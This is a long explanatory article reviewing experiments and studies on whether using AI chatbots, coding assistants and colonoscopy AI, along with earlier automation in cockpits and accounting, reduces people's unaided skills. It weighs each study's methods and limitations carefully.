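The most informative calculator studies tested pupils on paper afterwards. Since 2023, researchers have run similar experiments with chatbots, in which some people practise with AI, others practise without it, and then everyone works unaided. People who had used AI did worse in some of these experiments and better in others. Much seems to depend on whether they had the AI do the work or explain it.

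### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments on a total of 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a chatbot running GPT-5 for the first 12 problems. It already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem and were paid the same however many they got right, so the number they skipped gives some idea of how willing they were to try.

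People who'd had the chatbot solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who never had it. The chatbot group also skipped more of these problems.

Some of that gap probably comes from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions. But someone with AI who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. The researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

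The second experiment corrected this. All 667 participants first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers used the results to exclude about 12 per cent of each group. People without AI had a panel of worked examples, which the researchers removed when they took away the other group's chatbot, so both groups lost a source of help. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

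The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, then chose how one author would probably reply to the other. They answered five questions with or without the chatbot, then three more alone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
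|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, corrected | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so giving up explains part of the lower scores among people who'd had AI. Dividing the share of problems solved by the share attempted gives a rough idea of how much. In the second experiment, people who'd had AI attempted 90 per cent of the problems and solved 71 per cent, so they solved 79 per cent of those they attempted. The others attempted 93 per cent and solved 77 per cent, which gives 83 per cent. The gap falls from six points to four. In the reading experiment, it falls from 13 points to about 7. People who had used AI therefore attempted fewer problems and also solved a smaller share of those they attempted.

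Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the loss of persistence. After getting answers in seconds, people may find ordinary effort slow and tiresome. People who haven't struggled with a problem may also never find out that they could have solved it. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either.

Missed practice could explain much of the difference in scores. People without the chatbot had just worked through about a dozen fraction problems, and they saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared in the practice round. People who had worked out the answer, 11/20, themselves had an advantage over those who had copied it.

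### Asking for answers or for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot.

| How people used the chatbot | Share of the AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| *Never had the chatbot* | – | 77% | 7% |

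Participants chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the results can't establish that hints protect people's skill or that answers damage it. Those who ignored the chatbot scored 12 points higher than people who never had one. Neither group used AI, so those who ignored it were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Similar differences may explain part of the 11-point gap between those who took hints and those who took answers. The groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, which counts against a large difference in ability, but three problems can't measure ability precisely and are a poor test of patience.

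People who took answers from the AI also scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the opening ones. This doesn't show that they lost skill in the quarter of an hour between, because the final problems were harder. Each opening problem needed one step, while two of the final three needed more. People without AI scored about the same on both sets, probably because they had been practising.

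The people who took hints did no better than those who had practised without AI. So even if hints caused their higher scores, the hints only prevented a loss.

### Mathematics in a Turkish high school

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned the kind of help pupils got, so that pupils' own choices would not skew the comparison. Nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey took part in autumn 2023, across about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. During practice, one group had only their notes and textbook, another also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version that teachers had helped set up as a tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. All of them then took an exam without any help.

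Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice and 17 per cent lower in the exam. Pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam. These percentages are relative to the other pupils' scores. If pupils without AI had averaged 30 out of 100 both times, which is an invented figure, the results would have been:

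| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 30 |
| Plain chatbot | 44 | 25 |
| Guided tutor | 68 | About 30 |

The practice scores were a very poor guide to learning. Pupils with the tutor more than doubled their practice scores, yet they seem to have learned no more than pupils with a textbook. The scores could easily have misled the pupils too. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

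Bastani and colleagues believe that pupils used the plain chatbot as a crutch, but the two chatbots also differed in accuracy. In 2023, GPT-4 solved only about half of the practice problems, while the researchers had given the tutor the right solutions. Some pupils with the plain chatbot may have done badly in the exam because they had learned a wrong method, which would be less of a problem with current models. The experiment therefore doesn't show exactly how much of the improvement came from withholding answers.

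### Engineers learning a new library

Adults learning at work can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had all used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. The engineers had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program handle several jobs at once. Half of them had an AI assistant that could produce the whole solution on request. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

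The engineers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, against 67 per cent for those who had coded by hand. The AI group finished the task about two minutes faster, but this difference could have been due to chance. They were furthest behind on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This gap is worrying because engineers need this skill to check code that an AI has written.

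By watching screen recordings, the researchers identified six ways of using the assistant, which Anthropic describes in its own account of the experiment.

| How engineers used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
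| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

These groups are far too small for their exact scores to mean much, and the engineers chose their own methods. The highest score comes from two people, who may simply have been good programmers. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the engineers without AI, so their questions don't seem to have harmed them. Most surprisingly, having the assistant fix errors was the slowest method and had the lowest scores, so an engineer who repeatedly pastes in error messages may be losing both time and practice.

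### Better work after AI

The most direct contrary evidence comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a trial of 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Contractor and Reyes gave students 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half the rooms allowed AI and supplied a ChatGPT account, while the others banned AI. All students took a test without help straight afterwards and another about a week later.

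Students without AI got 56.3 per cent of the first test right, and access to AI added 7.2 points. A week later, students who hadn't had AI scored 50 per cent, and the others still scored 3.9 points higher. The later result is less certain, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if AI had no effect. Students who'd had AI also wrote somewhat better essays in the second session, when nobody had any help, but this result was about as uncertain as the second test result.

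Some of the gain on the first test may have come from cheating. More students in the AI rooms broke the rules, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the difference. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the smaller gain there doesn't have this problem.

Of the students who used AI, 61 per cent used it to learn, for example by getting explanations, 9 per cent had it do the work, and 27 per cent did both. The 9 per cent who had it do the work handed in much better essays in the first session, 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. This advantage had disappeared a week later, when they had to write alone. There were probably only six or seven of these students, but their results match those of people in the other experiments who took answers from AI.

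In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant. It suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore, and with its help they resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. When the software occasionally failed, agents who had worked with it still handled conversations faster than before they got it, and the improvement was greater among those who had followed its suggestions closely.

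An outage is an accidental test of what people can do without the AI, and a useful one because they are doing their real jobs. But the outages were rare, and the company didn't randomly choose which agents would follow the suggestions. Support agents also get faster with experience, so the researchers compared agents who got the AI at different times to separate its effect from that of experience. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that ready-made answers always prevent learning.

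Several other trials found gains in later unaided work:

- Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, which is a very large gain.
- Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, compared forms of help with mathematics problems in a study of 274 people. Learning gains were 17 per cent with hints written by ChatGPT and 1.85 per cent with no help.
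- *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a university physics course in which a specially designed AI tutor produced better results than active learning in class.
- An experiment by Autor and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes cite, found that senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not.

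Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 studies other than their own and found that people learned slightly more with AI, with test scores rising by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). But many of these experiments used systems designed for teaching, so their results are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. Researchers may also be more likely to publish successful trials. Fan cites a meta-analysis of AI in mathematics education that found substantial signs of this.

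### Brain recordings and surveys

Some of the most widely reported evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence from these experiments. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 adults write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the design as three 20-minute sessions over four months, followed by one in which 18 volunteers switched from ChatGPT to writing alone or the reverse. People who used ChatGPT were worse at quoting from the essay they had just written. They also showed weaker connectivity in their EEG recordings, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was less closely related.

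The weak recall is interesting but unsurprising, since people remember less of a text they didn't write. The brain recordings are easier to misread. Weaker connectivity during the task suggests that people worked differently with ChatGPT, and perhaps less hard, but it isn't a sign of damage.

The final session comes closer to a removal test, but only nine people went from ChatGPT to writing alone. This was their first unaided essay in the study, while the people they were compared with had already written three. In a published comment on the study, Milos Stankovic and colleagues also criticised the small sample, the analysis of the recordings, inconsistencies in the results and the lack of detail needed to repeat the work.

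Two surveys from 2025 are weaker still as evidence about skill. In one, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 professionals for examples of how they used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey helps explain when people check AI output, but it didn't test how well anyone could think without AI.

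Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that heavier users of AI handed over more of their thinking and scored lower on critical thinking. He questioned people only once, so the survey can't show whether the heavier AI use or the weaker critical thinking came first. People who dislike careful analysis may be more inclined to have a chatbot do it. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that neither Gerlich's survey nor the EEG study establishes a lasting decline.

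### Why the results differ

How people use AI probably explains much of the disagreement. Fan distinguishes the help a system offers from the mental work its user does. One pupil can ask an AI tutor for hints until almost nothing is left to work out, while another can take a complete answer from a chatbot and check every line. Researchers can randomly assign which system people get, but not how hard they think.

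A simple calculation shows how the same technology could help one group and harm another. In the Middlebury trial, a week after using AI, students who had worked with it were about 0.24 standard deviations ahead of students without AI on the test, and those who had it do the work were about 0.24 behind. Both estimates are very uncertain, but suppose they are right and apply everywhere. If a share *s* of users have AI do the work and the rest work with it, the average effect is

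0.24(1 − *s*) − 0.24*s* = 0.24(1 − 2*s*)

which is positive only if *s* is less than half. Leaving out the students who did both, *s* was about 13 per cent at Middlebury, giving a gain of 0.18. In the second fractions experiment, about 70 per cent of the people who used the chatbot mainly took answers, which would give a loss of about 0.1.

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a survey of college students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, in which 54 per cent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent used it as a shortcut to answers. Some students probably didn't admit to taking shortcuts. With a split this even, a small change in habits might turn an average gain into an average loss for students outside these experiments.

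The calculation assumes that the type of use causes the difference, but comparing people who chose their own methods can't establish that. Better evidence comes from six experiments, collected by Contractor and Reyes, in which researchers randomly steered some people towards using AI to learn. This raised later test scores in four of the six, so how people use AI does seem to matter. The gains were mostly modest, at 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations, with one of 0.78. In one of the other two experiments, written advice persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores didn't improve.

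The experiments also differed in what people had to learn. The Middlebury students needed facts and concepts about a new topic, which a clear explanation can supply. Fractions and programming involve procedures, which people mostly learn by doing them. A student can understand a chatbot's explanation of how to divide fractions and still get stuck when she has to divide them herself.

Participants' motivation also differed between the experiments. The Middlebury researchers told students that their task was to learn and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. The adults doing fractions earned the same whatever they scored and didn't know when they would lose the chatbot, so copying was a sensible way to finish quickly. The engineers knew a quiz was coming but were also encouraged to work as fast as possible. Most jobs and much homework reward people for finishing, so the less encouraging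 experiments are more relevant to them.

The support agents only partly fit this account, because their assistant gave them whole answers. But they saw good replies to the same kinds of problem many times a day, and they had to judge whether each one suited the customer. Chess players can learn from studying other people's games for similar reasons. People may learn from answers when similar problems recur and they have to do something with each answer. Neither condition holds for someone who copies the solution to a fraction problem to reach the next screen.

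### Short sessions and lasting loss

Most of these experiments can't show that AI makes people lose a skill. The adults in the fractions experiments had learned fractions as children, and 15 minutes with a chatbot won't have erased what they knew. Their lower scores may reflect missed practice or a drop in motivation when the help disappears, which Riva and colleagues caution about in immediate tests. Only missed practice seems likely to matter a week later.

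We also can't estimate the effect of a year's use by multiplying the effect of one session. The effect may shrink as people learn when a chatbot saves them effort and when it leaves them ignorant, which some of the students who had relied on AI could have discovered in the exam. Or it may grow, if each easy answer makes the next problem seem less worth attempting. Liu and colleagues worry about the second possibility, but they acknowledge that they don't know whether the effects they found last even a few hours. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which describes a trial in British schools, also calls for a different kind of study to measure lasting effects on learning.

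To show lasting loss of skill, a study would have to take AI away from people who had used it for months, not minutes, and test a skill they had before they started using it. That would be expensive, and METR's difficulty in recruiting programmers suggests that few people would agree to go without AI for months.

A few studies cover longer periods. In one, an experiment by André Barcaui that Fan describes, 120 students studied either with a chatbot or by traditional methods, then took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used the chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower. This is evidence that the harm can last for weeks, but the test covered material the students were meant to be learning, so it shows a failure to acquire knowledge and does not measure how quickly an established skill fades.

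*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covered a still longer period, using records from an online mathematics platform. It compared problems that students can easily hand to a chatbot with problems that are harder to hand over. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the first kind and, in supervised tests, became less likely to remember how to do them. In unsupervised tests, the odds of getting them right rose by 85 per cent compared with the other problems. If half of the answers had been right before, about 65 per cent would be right after such a rise.

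It is hard to explain without AI why results moved in opposite directions on supervised and unsupervised tests. A general decline in ability, or a change in the problems, should have affected both. But the platform doesn't record who used a chatbot, so the study can't measure the harm to any individual. FutureEd, an education research centre, also notes that the study is a working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed.

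Competitive programming offers a similar contrast between supervised and unsupervised work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete without supervision, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill among users who seemed to replace practice with it, but not among those who seemed to use it alongside their own practice. Yao inferred each user's group from practice records, so some users are probably in the wrong one. Users in both groups can submit equally good programs from home, but the leading student contests ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The people who qualified for those contests tended to have kept practising.

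## Do experienced professionals lose skills they already have?

A long test of whether AI erodes an established skill would be expensive to set up, but some hospitals have similar evidence that they didn't plan to collect. They now use AI during colonoscopies, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, and they have records of what their doctors found before and after they began using it. Airline pilots and accountants have worked with older kinds of automation for much longer, so their experience can show what happens over years.

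### Colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her performance is her adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The system analyses the video during the examination and marks suspected growths on the screen. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some of their work without it.

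The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months or so before AI was introduced and 648 from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. It fell at all four centres.

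The drop comes from comparing the periods before and after the AI arrived, and nobody assigned patients to those periods at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, correctly describes the study as a non-randomised before-and-after comparison. Some accounts wrongly call it randomised. It took place inside a randomised trial, in which the examination date determined whether a patient got AI.

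Budzyń and colleagues also report that the detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3 per cent. That allows two comparisons:

25.3 − 22.4 = +2.9 (against unaided work in the same months)

25.3 − 28.4 = −3.1 (against unaided work before AI arrived)

The researchers' interpretation is that the doctors had become worse at working alone, and the AI made up for only part of the loss. If so, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefits, because using AI has already made those doctors worse at working without it. But a simpler explanation is that the patients who came later had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered the detection rate both with and without AI.

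### Other explanations for the drop

The patients may well have differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 eligible colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first.

Among those examined without AI, the median age fell from 62 to 59. Age matters a great deal, because doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8 per cent of younger ones. For age alone to explain a 6-point drop, the share of older patients would have had to fall by

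6 / (35.6 − 14.8) = 0.29

or 29 percentage points. A three-year fall in median age suggests a much smaller change. The share of men also rose, from 38 to 45 per cent, which should have increased detection because men have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before.

However, researchers can adjust only for what they have recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the two groups probably remain.

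She also points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the tube out. A doctor who hurries will miss more. The centres were doing many more examinations, so their doctors may have rushed for reasons unrelated to AI. Or they may have inspected the bowel less patiently because they were used to having AI, which is the kind of effect the study was looking for.

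Another objection is that other measures did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, but it varies so much between patients that a drop of this size could more easily be due to chance. The lack of a significant fall in this measure is therefore only weak evidence against a loss of skill. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, because doctors found 0.062 of these per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. If doctors did lose skill, they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

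The drop was also very uneven. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. Some of this may be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Each doctor did an average of only about 42 unaided examinations in the first period and 34 in the second, so a few lucky months could have noticeably affected the rates.

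The researchers told The Hospitalist that a drop of this size, across several centres and most of the doctors, "points to a genuine change in behavior". The evidence better supports what they wrote in December 2025, in reply to letters in the journal that had published the study. There they called the result hypothesis-generating and said that better studies were needed to determine whether the effect was real.

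In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the drop but dispute what it means. They argue that when AI reliably points out growths, doctors may spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Such reallocation may happen, but none of the measures in the Polish study clearly improved.

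If AI did cause the drop, it probably affected attention more than knowledge. A doctor with decades of experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who use AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI's box to appear on the screen might search less actively when the AI is off. She could presumably break that habit faster than she could relearn a forgotten skill.

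### Later results from Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, describes a similar three-year test. A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it. Among 4,712 patients, matched to make the two groups similar, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25 per cent before the AI arrived even improved in their unaided work.

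This is fairly direct evidence against the Polish result, but the doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, also notes that it covered only one hospital and that the team included people who had developed the AI. However, the editorial wrongly says that the drop in the Polish study was largest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were very experienced.

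Henry and East (2026) noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the Japanese doctors found roughly twice as many invasive cancers when working without AI, and suggested that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors should have seen them with or without AI. The team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

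*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer to a removal test. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did a series of colonoscopies without AI, then a series with it, then another without it. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. This time the researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Polyps include adenomas and other growths, and doctors can count them without waiting for laboratory results.

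| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The less experienced doctors did better while using AI but seem to have neither gained nor lost lasting skill.

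The result for the experienced doctors is reassuring but imprecise. Its confidence interval includes a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp, which would lower their detection rate from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent. That is nearly as large as the Polish drop. AI also gave these doctors no measurable help. Some endoscopists in the study found its warning sound disturbing, and the researchers suspect that the experienced ones were less enthusiastic about the AI. If they largely ignored it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

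Another difference is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That could reconcile their result with the Polish one, but not with the Japanese one, since the Japanese doctors were still using AI too.

If AI is always available, patients may lose little even when their doctors' unaided skill declines. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at hospitals that received AI devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at those that didn't. These figures don't show how well the doctors who had the devices would do if the devices failed.

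### What airline pilots forget

Autopilots have done much of airline pilots' work for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They made more frequent and more serious mistakes in the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

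Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that keeping such skills may depend on how actively pilots follow the automation. A pilot who works out where the aircraft should be before checking the map is still practising navigation. But the study tested only 16 pilots and had no earlier scores for comparison, so it can't show how much skill each pilot had lost or whether mind-wandering caused the loss.

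Pilots' manual flying skills can also fade. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. These findings may be consistent with Casner's result, since a pilot can fly less precisely than she once did and still land safely.

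Endoscopists' work is closer to scanning instruments than to planning a route, and Casner's pilots kept their scanning skills fairly well. People who use AI to write, analyse or plan are handing over work more like navigation, which the pilots did not retain well. If the comparison holds, these people may lose more skill than the endoscopists.

### Accountants without their software

Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants whose firm had used software to manage its clients' fixed assets (long-term property such as buildings and machines). The software was ordinary automation, not AI. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the accountants had used it continuously for more than a decade, and when it was taken away they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

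Suppose a bakery buys an oven for £10,000 and expects it to last five years. Its accountant spreads the cost by recording an expense of £2,000 a year. If the bakery sells the oven for £5,000 after three years, its value in the accounts is still £4,000, so she records a gain of £1,000. The software calculates these figures once she enters the purchase and the sale. After ten years of using it, she may no longer remember why the bakery records a gain on an oven it sold for half what it paid.

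The researchers first described the case in 2018. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), they explained it as a feedback loop:

1. The software works well, so the accountants rely on it more.
2. Because nothing goes wrong, both they and their managers become complacent.
3. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, make less effort to keep up their own knowledge and check its results less carefully.
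4. Their skill fades. They are then less able to do the work themselves or to question the software, so they rely on it even more.

The loop can continue for years without anyone noticing, because the accounts are still correct. Managers who judge accountants by their finished work have no reason to arrange training, and the accountants can also mistake the software's competence for their own.

Each step is plausible, and the loop explains how careful people could forget something they were still responsible for. But the researchers built it from a case study of one firm, so they can't say how common it is, or how much of the forgetting would have happened anyway over ten years. An accountant can interrupt the loop at the third step by working out the gain on the oven before looking at the screen.

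### The operator who waits for a failure

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control of chemical and other processes. Designers tended to see operators as unreliable and tried to replace them, but left them the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators' main jobs became watching the system and taking over when it failed.

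Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at taking over from it. Operators who have spent years watching a process have had little practice at controlling it, so once-experienced operators may now be inexperienced. They also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. And they need to know what state the process is in, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

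Watching is hard too. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She saw that the problem could stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and had skills that their successors would never have the chance to learn. She suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may therefore require the greatest investment in training.

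The loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 is often cited as an example of pilots failing to take over from automation. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised this stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. One accident can't show how much skill the pilots had lost through using automation, but it does show how little time a person may have to understand a situation that the machine had been handling.

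### Checking an agent's work

People who supervise AI agents have both jobs Bainbridge described. Suppose an engineer reviews 50 code changes a day. If the agent gets one in ten wrong, she sees five faults a day, which keeps her alert and gives her practice at recognising them. With a better agent that gets one in a thousand wrong, a fault comes up about once a month, and she may have stopped reading closely by then.

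Her checking could get much worse and the final code still be better. Say she catches 80 per cent of the first agent's mistakes but only 30 per cent of the second's. For every 1,000 changes, the number of mistakes that get past her is

first agent: 100 × 0.2 = 20

second agent: 1 × 0.7 = 0.7

She would be worse off with the second agent only if each missed mistake did about 29 times as much harm. This is quite possible, since the failures that remain in a very reliable system may be unusual ones that nobody prepared for. Still, losing the skill to check is not enough by itself to make automation a bad choice.

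Taking over an agent's work may be harder than checking it. If an agent gets stuck after changing 30 files, the engineer has to work out what it did and why before she can finish the job, which she would already know if she had written the code herself. Shen and Tamkin's experiment adds to the concern, because the engineers who had used AI trailed those who hadn't by the most on finding faults in code.

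She has some advantages over a pilot or plant operator. Code can usually wait, so she can spend an afternoon on a change that puzzles her. She can run tests, have another AI system look for faults, and undo a bad change. The supervision problem is more serious for agents that act immediately and irreversibly, for example by sending payments or controlling equipment.

Organisations can make the problem worse by having AI handle routine cases and pass the exceptions to staff, as many do. Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi, who studies information science at the University of North Carolina, objects in HCAMag's *Skill decay* that this gives people the hardest cases while taking away the easier ones that would have developed their judgment. Experienced staff can draw on what they learned before the AI arrived, as Bainbridge's first generation of operators could, but their successors may never have learned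 it.

### What professionals and an international panel say

In a June 2026 survey of American health-care workers, 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians said they were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, Scientific American reports. Some endoscopists at the American veterans' hospitals also feared over-reliance, according to Calafiore, although 77 per cent of those who answered a survey there supported using the devices.

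These answers show that the worry is widespread, but they are weak evidence of actual loss. People misjudge how much time AI saves them, and they may be no better at judging its effect on their skills. A nurse may fear a loss that never happens, while the accountants had apparently lost skills without noticing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by researchers from some 30 countries, found emerging evidence that regularly handing mental work to AI may harm critical thinking and memory, according to HCAMag. The article says the report cited a study in which clinicians became 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI within three months. This is evidently the Polish study, in which the detection of precancerous growths fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The Norwegian trial, which came out after the report, is a further reason to treat the evidence as tentative.

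### Does lost skill come back?

No study of AI seems to have followed the same professionals through a loss of skill and a recovery. The Norwegian trial comes closest. After AI was removed, the experienced doctors' results were close to what they had been at the start, but these examinations took place, on average, about four months after their examinations with AI. Nobody tested the doctors without AI during the months when they were using it, so they may have lost some skill and regained it, or never lost any.

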